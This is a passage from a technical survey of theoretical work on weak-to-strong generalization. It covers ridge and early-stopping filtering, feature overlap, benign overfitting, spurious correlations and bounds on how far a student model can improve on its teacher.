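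The subspaces in Awano and Suzuki's theorem raise the same issue. In their simulation, the researchers placed the student's neurons in the right subspace without pretraining. A random subspace of 128 dimensions out of 1,024 would contain, on average, only an eighth of the target direction's squared length, so the best direction in it would have an alignment of about 0.35 with the target. Someone who knew which inputs mattered could choose a better subspace by hand. But for tasks like answering film questions as a pirate, nobody knows how to write down the relevant concepts, and the students in all the language experiments got them from pretraining.

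## Accounts in which the student's features leave out the teacher's errors

A student that trains only a linear head outperforms its teacher if it filters out more of the teacher's error than it loses by failing to fit the target. The misfit theorems don't explain why the student's features would be unable to represent the teacher's errors. Several papers explain this by modeling the teacher's features as well as the student's. The teacher's errors come from its own features, so a student with different features may copy those errors only weakly or not at all.

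A student with a linear head can copy the teacher's errors faintly because the head learns some directions (weighted sums of its features) more readily than others. In ridge regression with plenty of data, the head learns a share λ/(λ + β) of the labels' component along a given direction, where λ is the variance of the features along that direction and β is the penalty on large weights. Suppose β is 1, the target lies along a direction with variance 9, and the teacher's error, equal in size to the target, lies along a direction with variance 1/9. The student learns 90 per cent of the target and 10 per cent of the error. If the teacher's mean squared error is 1, the student's is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, where the first term comes from the part of the target it misses and the second from the part of the error it copies.

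The papers extend this linear picture to the fine-tuning of whole networks by assuming that training barely changes the weights. The network then behaves like a linear head on fixed features, one for each weight. Each feature measures how much a small change in its weight would alter the output.

### Noise that the student inherits or averages away

In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a teacher and a student that can both represent the target almost exactly. The teacher still makes errors because it trains on only n labels, which contain random noise with variance σ². The student trains on N weak labels.

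Each model has an intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions that its features span. Let this be d_T for the teacher and d_S for the student, and let k measure the overlap between the two sets of directions. If the models share exactly ten directions and the rest are perpendicular, k is 10. For features with a Gaussian distribution, the part of each model's error that comes from noise is

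teacher's variance = σ²d_T / (n − d_T − 1)

student's variance = σ²(k + (d_S/N)(d_T − k)) / (n − d_T − 1)

The noise spreads the teacher's error over all d_T of the teacher's feature directions. The student can represent the error in the k directions it shares with the teacher, so it reproduces that part of the error, and training on more weak labels does not reduce it. The error in the teacher's other directions is statistically independent of the student's features and acts like random label noise. A student that fits d_S weights to N labels fits only a fraction d_S/N of this noise.

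Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's brand. A student might use the logo, which takes few features, while a teacher might use the shape of the body, which takes many. The teacher's mistakes about body shapes have little to do with logos, so they largely cancel out when the student learns to link logos to brands.

Suppose the teacher has 200 dimensions, the student has 100, n = 401 and σ² = 1. The teacher's variance is then 200/200 = 1, and the student's variance depends on the overlap and the number of weak labels.

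| Overlap k | 1,000 weak labels | 10,000 weak labels | Unlimited weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| 90 | 0.505 | 0.456 | 0.450 |

The student beats its teacher in every cell. But a developer could also train the strong model directly on the teacher's 401 labels, which would give a variance of 100/300 = 0.33. Weak labels are better than this only in the first row. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with these dimensions and overlaps. With an overlap of 10, the student could beat both its teacher and the directly trained model, but with an overlap of 90 it beat only its teacher.

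The formula covers noise but not systematic error. For systematic error, the theorem guarantees only that the student's error is at most the teacher's plus the part of the target that the student's features don't capture. When the researchers reduced the simulation's noise to about the size of the systematic errors, the student could fail to beat its teacher. This limits how much the account can explain in language models, where Xu and colleagues found that larger students improved mainly by reducing systematic error.

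### Measuring the overlap between real models

Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of overlap in pretrained models. In one experiment, models estimated people's ages from photographs. The student, CLIP, was trained on images and their captions and had an intrinsic dimension of 443. The teachers were five image classifiers from the ResNet family. The student recovered more of the performance gap when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of the teacher's dimension.

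This evidence is weaker than it appears. The two models represent an image with lists of different lengths, 768 numbers for CLIP and 512 or 2,048 for the ResNets, and the researchers used a random matrix to match the lengths. A random matrix cannot preserve which of the teacher's features correspond to which of the student's. Two randomly placed sets of a and b directions in a space of D dimensions have an average overlap of ab/D. If D is the length of the shorter list, this formula reproduces the estimates almost exactly.

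| Teacher | Teacher's intrinsic dimension | Estimated overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 |
| ResNet34 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 |
| ResNet50 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 |
| ResNet101 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 |
| ResNet152 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 |

The estimates therefore reflect the sizes of the models' representations, not how much they overlap. The simulations do test the role of overlap, because the researchers set the amount of overlap themselves. In another experiment on the photographs, the students recovered a larger share of the gap when the researchers added random errors to the ages in the training data, which supports the role of noise.

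### Errors copied in training but not on new inputs

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) compares the teacher and student input by input, which avoids having to match their features. It also allows for systematic errors, since it doesn't assume the teacher's features can express the target.

One account divides each model's representation into two parts. The principal representation consists of the directions along which a training sample reliably reflects the whole population. There may be very many other directions, but each has little variance, and their values for one input are nearly unrelated to their values for another. A model can use these other directions to memorize its training labels, but this barely affects its answers to new inputs.

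Let y be the list of correct labels for the student's n training inputs. Let P_T be the operation that keeps the part of such a list that the teacher can fit with its principal representation, allowing for regularization, and let P_S be the same operation for the student. The main theorem compares the student with the ceiling model, which trains on correct labels. With high probability, and up to an error that vanishes as the samples grow, the mean squared difference between their predictions is

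‖P_S(y − P_T y)‖² / n

The bracket contains the teacher's error, which is what the teacher cannot learn. Applying P_S keeps the part of that error that the student can express, which is the part it copies. If the ceiling model is nearly perfect, the formula gives the student's own error.

In one of their examples, the correct answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's principal representation is y itself. The teacher's is a noisy version, √0.6 y + √0.4 z, where z is an independent random number, also with variance 1. Regression on this feature gives

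teacher's answer = 0.6y + √0.24 z

The teacher shrinks the correct answer, y, by 0.4y and adds √0.24 z, so its mean squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The student can express only multiples of y, so it copies the shrinkage but drops the z term. It answers 0.6y, with a mean squared error of 0.16. This answer always has the same sign as y, so the student would always be right if only the sign mattered.

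Each model also has a very large number of small random features, and the student uses its own to fit the weak labels almost perfectly, including their z terms. Its error on new inputs is still 0.16, which statisticians call benign overfitting. The misfit is close to zero on the training examples but 0.24 on new inputs, and only the second figure matches the gain. Someone who measured misfit only on the training examples would wrongly conclude that the student had copied its teacher. In the expansion theorems, by contrast, a student corrects wrong labels by not fitting them.

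### Predicting the student's error without labels

The formula requires the correct labels y, but one can bound it without them by finding the most that could remain of any list of labels after both operations. Xue and colleagues computed this worst case from the two models' representations of unlabelled inputs and compared it with the student's measured error in experiments that each used one student and many teachers.

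| Task | Student | Teachers | What the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear head |
| Two sets of ethical judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 models that turn text into numbers | Linear head |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | All weights |

The metric and the student's error had a strong rank correlation in all three experiments. The third result is the most surprising, because the theorem assumes a fixed representation and that experiment fine-tuned the models. The researchers computed the metric from the models' activations before fine-tuning, and even its worst settings gave a correlation of about 0.6 on each dataset. Among the smaller teachers, representation size was a poor predictor, so the metric does more than rank models by size.

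The prediction in this last experiment depended partly on labels. Xue and colleagues tuned the metric's settings separately for each dataset and reported the best result, which they could identify only by using the students' true errors. They also predicted the student's error rather than its gain over the teacher. A better teacher makes fewer errors for the student to copy, so some of the correlation may reflect the teachers' accuracy.

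Li and Cai showed that unlabelled data cannot determine the gain in general, so calculating it without labels requires additional assumptions. They identify one that suffices for linear models. Suppose the teacher is a known linear function of the target, such as its least-squares fit on known features. The teacher's outputs then determine all of the target except the component that this function discards. One can calculate the gain without labels if and only if the student's outputs contain nothing in the discarded component. A student that learns something the teacher's features miss entirely does not satisfy this condition, so measuring its gain still requires correct labels.

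### Teachers that are barely better than chance

The teacher in the previous example had a strong signal, but *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) proves that a student can approach perfect accuracy even when its teacher approaches random guessing.

The data follow a spiked covariance model, in which a few directions have much more variance than the very many others. The correct label for each input, yes or no, is the sign of its value along one of these high-variance directions. The teacher learns from n correct labels and then labels m further inputs for the student. The teacher and student each use the smallest weights that fit all their training labels exactly. This rule relies on high-variance directions where possible, because they need less weight.

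The theorem describes how the sizes grow with n. The student has n^p features, of which n^r are favoured, and a favoured direction has a variance of about n^(p−F), compared with about 1 for the others. A smaller F means stronger favouring. The teacher has its own values p_T and F_T, and its features are a subset of the student's. The teacher's accuracy tends to 50 per cent if p_T + 1 is less than 2F_T. With m = n^u weak labels, the student's error behaves as follows:

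- it tends to 0 if u > F_T − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2F)
- it tends to 1/2 if u is below that threshold

The theorem also requires F_T to be above 1 and u to be below both F and (p + 1 + F − F_T)/2.

In one example, both models have p = 2 and r = 0.5, with F = 1.3 for the student and F_T = 1.6 for the teacher. The teacher approaches random guessing, since 3 is less than 3.2. The threshold is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2, so the student fails when u is below 1.2 and succeeds when u is between 1.2 and 1.3. At n = 10,000, both models have 100 million features, of which 100 are favoured. The favoured directions have a variance of about 630 for the student and 40 for the teacher. The student fails with fewer than about 63,000 weak labels and succeeds with 63,000 to 158,000. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theorem describes a limit and omits constant factors.

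The proof tracks how much of the correct direction survives both rounds of training. In it, the student's score for a new input is the input's value along the correct direction, multiplied by a number λ, plus independent noise of size 1. The student's accuracy is then 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π, which is 53 per cent when λ is 0.1 and 97 per cent when λ is 10. The teacher's rule contains a little of the correct direction and tiny amounts of many others. The student's features strengthen the correct direction, and with enough weak labels its contribution outgrows the noise. The student memorizes the rest of the teacher's rule with many small weights that hardly affect new inputs.

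This student can represent its teacher's rule exactly. But it has far fewer labels than features, so the labels do not determine its weights, and it does not end up copying the rule. Wu and Sahai expect imitation to begin once the weak labels greatly outnumber the features. They also expect it to begin earlier if the student's features moderately emphasize a direction that the teacher wrongly relies on, but they do not prove this.

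The student can succeed where the teacher fails only if their features differ. If both have the same values of p, F and r, their conditions for success are the same, so a model cannot use this method to improve on its own random guessing. The correct direction must also be one of the favoured ones. Wu and Sahai argue that otherwise the student's error would move between two intermediate levels instead of from 1/2 to 0. In their simulations, with n = 50, the student's accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping. This gradual rise is expected so far from the limit.

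### Similarity between teacher and student

If different features help a student, pairs of models that make different mistakes should show larger improvements. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with a measure of how similar two models' answers are:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

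The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, models that are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 81 per cent, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

The experiment paired four teachers of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion. Each of the 12 pairs trained on 15 language tasks, with the confidence term from Burns and colleagues. The researchers measured how similar each student was to its teacher before the student saw any weak labels, and then how much training on those labels raised the student's accuracy. The correlation between the two was −0.85, so students improved more when they were less similar to their teachers.

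Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts far behind a teacher trained on the task has more to learn from it, and its answers also tend to be less similar to the teacher's. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, still statistically significant, but similarity accounted for only about 12 per cent of the remaining variation. The experiment also does not establish that dissimilarity causes the improvement. Goel and colleagues point out that showing this would require a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

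On average, students answered 75.1 per cent of questions correctly before weak training and 82.5 per cent afterwards. The teachers scored 79.2 per cent and the ceiling models 86.3 per cent. To find where the improvement came from, the researchers grouped the test questions by whether the teacher and the ceiling model had answered them correctly.

When the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student was right 71.9 per cent of the time, as the filtering accounts predict. When the teacher was right and the ceiling model wrong, the student was right 42.2 per cent of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the teacher had and the student lacked. Filtering cannot explain this transfer, because it only removes information from the teacher's labels. But 42.2 per cent probably overstates the transfer, because two copies of a strong model trained on different labels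 will disagree on some questions even without any transfer, and when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If dissimilarity does cause larger gains, this trend would make weak-to-strong training less effective as models improve.

### When the filter lets errors through

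A student's features can leave out a teacher's errors on one population but include them on another. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, using data with a majority group and a minority group. In pictures of cows and camels, for example, most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, and the minority group consists of animals against unusual backgrounds.

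In this model, core features such as the animal's shape determine the correct answer. The teacher's features mix shape with many background details, and the student's mix it with fewer. The teacher and student also both have the core features in unmixed form, so both can represent the target. Their errors come from noise in the teacher's training labels. The minority makes up a share η_T of the teacher's labelled data and η_S of the student's unlabelled data.

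If the two shares are equal, the student always beats its teacher once it has enough weak labels. If they differ, the student can do worse than its teacher even with unlimited weak labels, and the gain tends to shrink as (η_T − η_S)² grows.

A simplified case shows why. Let z be a core feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and let b be an independent number describing the background, also with variance 1. The correct answer is a multiple of z. The teacher fits (β₀ + β₁b)z to n noisy labels. The correct value of β₁ is zero, but the noise makes the teacher's estimate slightly wrong. The student has only the feature z. With unlimited weak labels, it learns to multiply z by the average of β₀ + β₁b over its own data. If the average background differs by δ between the two datasets, then for large n

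student's error = (1 + δ²)σ²/n

teacher's error on data like its own = 2σ²/n

The student gains if δ is less than 1 and loses if it is greater. Its features exclude the background completely, but the teacher's error in β₁ becomes an error in the weight on z, which the student can represent. The teacher's rule is most reliable near the average background of its own training data, and the student has learned the rule for a different average background.

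This does not contradict the projection theorem of Charikar and colleagues, which covers only data like the student's own. On such data, the teacher's error is (2 + δ²)σ²/n, and the student's is still lower by σ²/n.

Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Their method doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. It consistently improved on plain training with the weak teacher's labels across ten pairs of models and image benchmarks with spurious correlations.

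Even when the population stays the same, the most accurate teacher may not produce the best student, as the earlier choice among three teachers showed. The same problem arises when a developer combines several teachers. Suppose the student can represent the target, and two teachers make uncorrelated errors. The first has a squared error of 10, of which the student would inherit 0.1. The second has a squared error of 2, of which the student would inherit 1.9. The usual method weights each teacher by the inverse of its error, which gives the first a weight of 1/6 and the student an error of 1.32. Weighting by the inverse of the inherited error gives the first teacher a weight of 0.95 and reduces the student's error to 0.095. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between the student's errors under these two weightings can be arbitrarily large. Comparing the teachers does not solve the problem either,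 because an error they all share does not make them disagree.

### Features that the papers call pretrained

Dong and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, Wu and Sahai, and Liu and colleagues all attribute the models' features to pretraining. But their proofs assume features that already have the required properties, and don't use how those features arose. The proof by Dong and colleagues depends on the number of directions and their overlap, the one by Xue and colleagues on a reliable principal part, and the one by Wu and Sahai on a favoured direction that matches the target. In the simulations by Dong and colleagues and by Wu and Sahai, the features are random numbers drawn from a chosen distribution, and the models are not pretrained.

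Pretraining is a reason to expect such features in practice. Dong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer dimensions for a given task. Their own measurements are mixed. On film-review phrases, the student needed 700 dimensions and its teachers needed between 4,000 and 8,500. On the photographs, CLIP needed 443 dimensions, more than twice as many as the two smallest ResNets. They also note that a low dimension helps mainly against noise. When the teacher's errors are systematic, a strong student may need more dimensions to represent the target.

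Every student in the experiments on real data was pretrained, so those experiments do not show how a student without pretraining would perform. In their molecular experiment, Xue and colleagues varied pretraining only among the teachers, from one to 50 passes through the data. Some narrow teachers produced better students than wider ones did, probably because the narrow teachers had trained for longer. This is evidence that pretraining improves a teacher's representation.

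In the regime of Wu and Sahai's theorem, the student has to start with features that already emphasize the favoured directions, because principal component analysis, the standard method for finding high-variance directions, cannot recover them from all the inputs that both models see. In the numerical example, 100 favoured features chosen at random from 100 million would have a one-in-a-million chance of including the correct one. An untrained network can do better than random choice when its architecture happens to favour the target.

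## Untrained networks with more random features than their teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a student can outperform its teacher even when neither model's features have been trained. Both models are two-layer networks with random first layers, and the student has more features than the teacher. The result shows that weak-to-strong generalization does not require pretraining, but the target has to suit the inductive bias that comes from the network and its inputs. The paper also proves limits on the student's gain that apply even with pretrained features.

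### Two networks that differ only in width

A random-feature network with M units computes

f(x) = w₁σ(u₁·x) + … + w_Mσ(u_M·x)

Each unit multiplies the input x by a random weight vector u and passes the result through a fixed activation function σ. The units' outputs are the network's features. Training changes only the output weights w.

Both networks' random weights come from the same distribution. The teacher has M units and the student has infinitely many, which simplifies the proofs, though the results extend to finite students that are wide enough. The teacher trains on unlimited correct labels until its error is as low as its features allow, so only its width limits its accuracy. The student starts with output weights of zero and trains on the teacher's labels for an unlimited supply of inputs. All errors are mean squared errors, scaled so that answering zero to every input gives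 an error of 1.

A student this wide can represent its teacher's function exactly and would copy it if trained to convergence. Medvedev and colleagues therefore use early stopping, which ends training before the student fully fits the weak labels.

### How early stopping filters the teacher's output

The output of a very wide network splits into independent directions, each of which is a function of the input. Each direction has a strength ψ, which measures how much the network's features vary along it. If b is the teacher's output along a direction and c is the student's, gradient descent with very small steps changes c at the rate ψ(b − c). Since c starts at zero, after training time t it is

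c = (1 − e^(−ψt)) b

The student therefore reproduces the teacher's output quickly along strong directions and slowly along weak ones. Stopping training early acts as the same kind of filter as the penalty in ridge regression.

Suppose there are two directions, with strengths 1 and 0.01. The target has a mean square of 1 and lies entirely along one of them. The teacher outputs the whole target plus an error of mean square 0.1 along the other. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3 per cent of the teacher's output along the strong direction and 4.9 per cent along the weak one. If the target lies along the strong direction, the student's error is

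0.0067² + 0.1 × 0.0488² ≈ 0.0003

If the target and the error change places, it is

0.9512² + 0.1 × 0.9933² ≈ 1.0

The table follows both cases through training.

| Training time t | Student's error, target in the strong direction | Student's error, target in the weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.099 | 0.10 |

When the target lies in the strong direction, the student is far better than its teacher at t = 5 and almost identical to it at t = 500. No stopping time produces a gain when the target lies in the weak direction, because the student learns the teacher's error first. The network is equally untrained in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the target lies in the direction the network learns fastest.

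The student can improve on the teacher only if the directions differ in strength. If all directions were equally strong, early stopping would only multiply the teacher's output by a number below 1. That cannot reduce the error when the teacher has already minimized it, because the teacher's output already has the best scale. Likewise, in the earlier calculation, random features that treated all directions equally never improved on a useful teacher.

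### Why the student's error can be the square of the teacher's

Training would not produce the teacher in this example, because shrinking its output slightly would reduce its error. A teacher that minimizes its squared error and still has an error of L outputs (1 − L) times the target, plus an unrelated part with a mean square of L(1 − L). With L = 0.1, it outputs 0.9 times the target plus an unrelated part with a mean square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the target contributes the remaining 0.01 of the error.

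If the target lies along the strong direction, the student's error at t = 5 is now 0.011 instead of 0.0003. Early stopping removes nearly all of the unrelated part but cannot restore the missing tenth of the target. A student that removed the unrelated part completely and changed nothing else would have an error of exactly L². The student in the earlier three-input example did this. On this scale, its teacher's error was 1/7, and the student learned 6/7 of each correct answer, so its error was 1/49.

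Medvedev and colleagues prove a general bound for this kind of filtering. It requires the target to lie entirely within the student's strongest directions. Let ψ₁ be the strength of the weakest direction among these, ψ₂ the strength of the strongest direction outside them, and κ a lower limit on the share of the teacher's error that lies outside them. If the target has a mean square of 1, then

student's error ≤ (1 − κ(1 − ψ₂²t²)) L + e^(−ψ₁t) / (2 − e^(−ψ₁t))

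The first term covers the teacher's errors that the student has copied, and the last covers the part of the target that the student has not yet learned. Both can be small only if ψ₁ is much larger than ψ₂, so that the student can stop after learning the target's directions but before learning much along the others. In the example, κ is 0.9 and the bound is 0.014, slightly above the actual error of 0.011. The bound applies to any teacher that minimizes its error on a fixed set of features, random or not.

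### Linear networks

The first of their models uses a linear activation function, σ(z) = z. The input has d coordinates with a Gaussian distribution. The first k have variance 1, and each of the others has the much smaller variance (d − k)^(−2/3). The target is a linear function of the first k coordinates only, and the teacher has (d − k)^(2/3) units. If d is larger than k by at least a constant times k³, and training stops at a time proportional to log M, then with probability at least 0.99

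student's error ≤ k × (teacher's error)²

up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

Suppose k = 1 and the teacher has 10,000 units. There are a million weak coordinates, each with variance 1/10,000, so their total variance is 100. Each of the teacher's units mixes the strong coordinate with all the weak ones. The teacher can extract the strong coordinate by averaging its units with suitable weights, but this only divides the variance from the weak coordinates by the number of units. That leaves 100/10,000 = 0.01, which is roughly the teacher's error.

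For a very wide student, the directions are the coordinates, and their strengths are the variances. At t = log 10,000, or about 9.2, the student has learned all but a ten-thousandth of the teacher's output along the strong coordinate, and has learned less than a thousandth of it along the weak ones. The student's remaining error comes mainly from the shrinkage of the target and is about 0.01² = 0.0001.

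In this theorem, both errors approach zero as the networks grow. A variant keeps the teacher's error roughly constant as the width and the number of coordinates increase together, and bounds the student's error by 100 times the square of the teacher's. The student is therefore guaranteed to outperform the teacher only when the teacher's error is below 0.01.

The preference for the right coordinate comes from the data here, since nothing in the network favours one coordinate over another. Medvedev and colleagues note that the inputs could also represent the output of earlier layers. Pretraining those layers might then give the relevant coordinates high variance, but so might a convenient choice of units of measurement.

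### ReLU networks

The other model uses the ReLU activation function, which outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs and the random weight vectors are uniformly distributed on a sphere in d dimensions. All input coordinates have the same variance, so the uneven strengths come from the network itself. A wide ReLU network learns simple, slowly varying functions of the input before more complicated ones.

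The target must be an even polynomial of degree at most k, optionally plus a linear function. An even polynomial gives the same value for x and −x. The restriction arises because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, and |z| is even. A sum of ReLU units is therefore a linear function plus an even function, so no number of them can produce a purely cubic function.

If the teacher has at least on the order of d^(2k) units, the theorem gives a suitable stopping time for which, with probability at least 1 − 3/M,

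student's error ≤ C × (log² M + log² L) / √M × L

where L is the teacher's error and C depends on d and k. The ratio of the student's error to the teacher's therefore tends to zero as the teacher gets wider. In terms of the performance gap recovered, the student approaches 1.

Comparing the errors directly requires knowing how fast the teacher's error L falls as M grows. Medvedev and colleagues assume Gaussian universality, meaning that the errors stay the same if Gaussian variables with the same variances replace the network's directions. Under this assumption, and with d above 200, L cannot fall faster than about M^(−1.02). The factor 1/√M is then at most about L^0.49, so the student's error is at most on the order of L^1.49, apart from logarithmic factors. The researchers expect the true exponent to be higher.

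Their simulations support this. They trained ReLU teachers with 16 to 256 units on a linear target and gave the student 16,384 units. For the linear network, they used the formula for early stopping to calculate the output of an infinitely wide student. The table shows the curves that best fit the results.

| Network | Input dimensions | Student's error for a teacher's error of L |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16 | 0.76 × L^1.55 |
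| ReLU | 32 | 1.18 × L^1.85 |
| ReLU | 64 | 1.20 × L^1.90 |
| Linear, k = 1 | M^(3/2) | 1.12 × L^2.03 |

Medvedev and colleagues suspect that the exponent was lower in 16 dimensions because the student was not wide enough, since halving its width changed the results most there. In both kinds of network, training for too long brought the student's error back to its teacher's level.

The fitted curves use the best stopping time for each teacher. The researchers found it by measuring the student's error against the true target, which someone with only weak labels could not do. The theorems show that a good stopping time exists, but they also don't show how to find it from the teacher's labels, because their stopping times depend on the strength of the directions that contain the target.

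### How far the student can improve

A quadratic improvement is also the largest possible in these models. The proof uses a property called shrinkage optimality, which a trained model has if multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1 would not bring that output closer to the training labels. A teacher that minimizes its squared error has this property with respect to the correct labels. A student trained by gradient descent from zero weights has it with respect to the weak labels, no matter when training stops.

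The argument is geometrical. Let f be the target, with ‖f‖² = 1, and let g be the teacher, with error L. If g minimizes the squared error, then f − g is perpendicular to g, so ‖g‖² = 1 − L. Shrinkage optimality places the student somewhere in the ball that has the line from zero to g as its diameter. The centre of this ball is g/2 and its radius is √(1 − L)/2. The distance from f to the centre is √(1 + 3L)/2. Subtracting the radius gives the smallest possible distance between student and target, so

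student's error ≥ ¼ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² ≥ ¾L²

Medvedev and colleagues show that teachers with only the weaker property of shrinkage optimality lead to the same limit.

They also consider a chain of students, each trained on the labels of the one before. A chain can do somewhat better than a single student, but no student's output can have a larger mean square than the original teacher's. Every student's error is therefore at least (1 − √(1 − L))², which is at least ¼L².

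| Teacher's error | Lowest possible error for one student | Largest share of the teacher's error removed | Lowest possible error for a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 99% | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 91% | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 62% | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 28% | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.81 |

A student can be better than a good teacher by a large factor, but it cannot be good if its teacher is barely better than always answering zero. One might hope for the reverse from weak supervision, since a large improvement would be most useful when the teacher is poor.

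The proof does not depend on where the student's features came from, so, as Medvedev and colleagues emphasize, the limit also applies when the features are pretrained or otherwise more informative than the teacher's. The limit holds for any convex hypothesis class that contains the zero function, and for any convex penalty that is smallest at zero. Pretrained features can help a student reach the limit, but a student that trains a new output head from zero on those features cannot go below it.

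The limit does not apply if the student starts from pretrained output weights or if a penalty keeps it close to them. If the pretrained model has an error of 0.001, stopping training immediately leaves that error unchanged, however bad the teacher is. Medvedev and colleagues call this a specialized bias, which favours a particular function, whereas features and a starting point of zero favour only certain directions. Pretraining can therefore help in a way that better features alone cannot. The limit also does not cover training that changes the features, as in the main language-model experiments by Burns and colleagues.

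The teacher must also have shrinkage optimality. In the earlier comparison of three teachers, the one with labels (4, 2, 2) for the correct answers (1, 2, 3) had a perfect student. That teacher's labels were too large, so shrinking them would have reduced its error, and the limit does not apply to it.

The limit is consistent with Wu and Sahai's theorem, in which a student approaches perfect accuracy although its teacher approaches random guessing, because the theorem concerns only how often the sign of the output is right, not the output's size. For example, a teacher with a squared error of 0.99 could output 0.01 times the target, plus an unrelated part about ten times as large. If both parts are Gaussian, the teacher gets the sign right 53 per cent of the time. A student that removed the whole unrelated part would always get the sign right, but its squared error would still be 0.98 because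 it would output only 0.01 times the target. In Wu and Sahai's proof, the correct signal in the student's output also shrinks towards zero as the number of labels grows, but the noise shrinks faster.

### When the gain is quadratic

The theorem for ReLU networks has an exponent of 1.49, below the limit of 2. Oliveira and Paquette close this gap for some targets by using random matrix theory to calculate the typical errors of both networks. Their formulas hold for any stopping time and show which targets allow a quadratic gain.

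They describe targets using spherical harmonics, basic patterns that can be combined to build any function on a sphere. Harmonics of degree 1 are linear functions, and the product of two different coordinates is a harmonic of degree 2. In d dimensions there are about d^k harmonics of degree k, and each has a strength of about d^(−k−1) in a wide ReLU network. The student therefore takes about d² times as long to learn a harmonic of degree 4 as one of degree 2.

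Suppose the target is a single harmonic of degree k and the teacher has d^α units. If α is greater than k, the teacher's error is on the order of d^(−(α−k)), and with a suitable stopping time the student's error is on the order of the square of the teacher's. If α is smaller than k, neither the teacher nor the student can learn the target.

This requires a much smaller teacher than the earlier theorem. For a target of degree 2 in 100 dimensions, α must exceed 2, which means more than about 10,000 units. The bound by Medvedev and colleagues shows an improvement in the same setting only when α exceeds 4, or about 100 million units. However, their bound holds with high probability for actual random networks of a given size, while the results of Oliveira and Paquette describe the limit of many dimensions and assume Gaussian universality. In simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, the formulas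 closely matched the errors of actual random-feature teachers and their students.

The gain persists over a wide range of stopping times. The table shows the case of a degree-2 target and a teacher with d⁵ units, whose error is on the order of d^(−3).

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Order of the student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | d^(−6) |
| 4 | d^(−5) |
| 6 | d^(−3) |

If the student stops before degree 2, it has not learned the target. If it continues to degree 4, it starts to copy the teacher's errors but is still much better than the teacher. The gain disappears at degree 6, because most of the teacher's errors lie near the highest degree that the teacher has enough units to learn.

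A target that combines several degrees can make a quadratic gain impossible. On average, the teacher shrinks the target in each direction by a fraction that is small for strong directions and close to 1 for directions beyond its capacity. The teacher's error is the average of these fractions, weighted by how much of the target lies in each direction. The student's error is at least the same weighted average of their squares. That average is at least the square of the teacher's error, and equals it only when the fractions are all the same, as they are for a target of a single degree, where all the directions are equally strong.

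For example, suppose the teacher completely misses 1 per cent of the target, measured by mean square, and shrinks the other 99 per cent, with a relative squared error of 0.001. The teacher's error is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 ≈ 0.011. The student's error is at least 0.010, because the student cannot recover what the teacher missed. A large gain therefore requires the teacher to have the capacity to learn every part of the target, as well as a small error.

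Even if it does, the parts may require different stopping times. For example, with the teacher from the table, we can add a small degree-4 part to the target, with a mean square of order d^(−5). If the student stops after degree 2, it misses this part and has an error of order d^(−5). If it continues to degree 4, it copies enough of the teacher's errors to have an error of the same order. The lowest error the student can reach is therefore of order d^(−5), the teacher's error to the power 5/3, instead of d^(−6).

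Oliveira and Paquette derive a general condition from this trade-off. The student's error shrinks faster than the teacher's, by a power of d, if the student stops before the highest degree the teacher can learn and the part of the target above the stopping degree is negligible compared with the teacher's error. A teacher with enough capacity for the whole target allows such a gain whatever the mixture, although the gain need not be quadratic.

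The activation function determines which degrees a network can represent. Tanh networks can represent only odd degrees, so they can learn a cubic target that a ReLU network cannot, but they cannot learn a quadratic target. For the degrees the network can represent, Oliveira and Paquette prove the same quadratic result, as long as the network can also represent some degree beyond the teacher's capacity. Choosing an activation function can therefore give a network a suitable bias without pretraining, but the choice requires knowing something about the target.

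### Scaling laws with limited data

The teachers in these theorems have unlimited correct labels. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study teachers that train on n labels with random noise. The teacher and student both have random features and use ridge regression instead of early stopping. They ask whether training the student on the teacher's labels can improve the scaling law, meaning the power of n at which the error falls.

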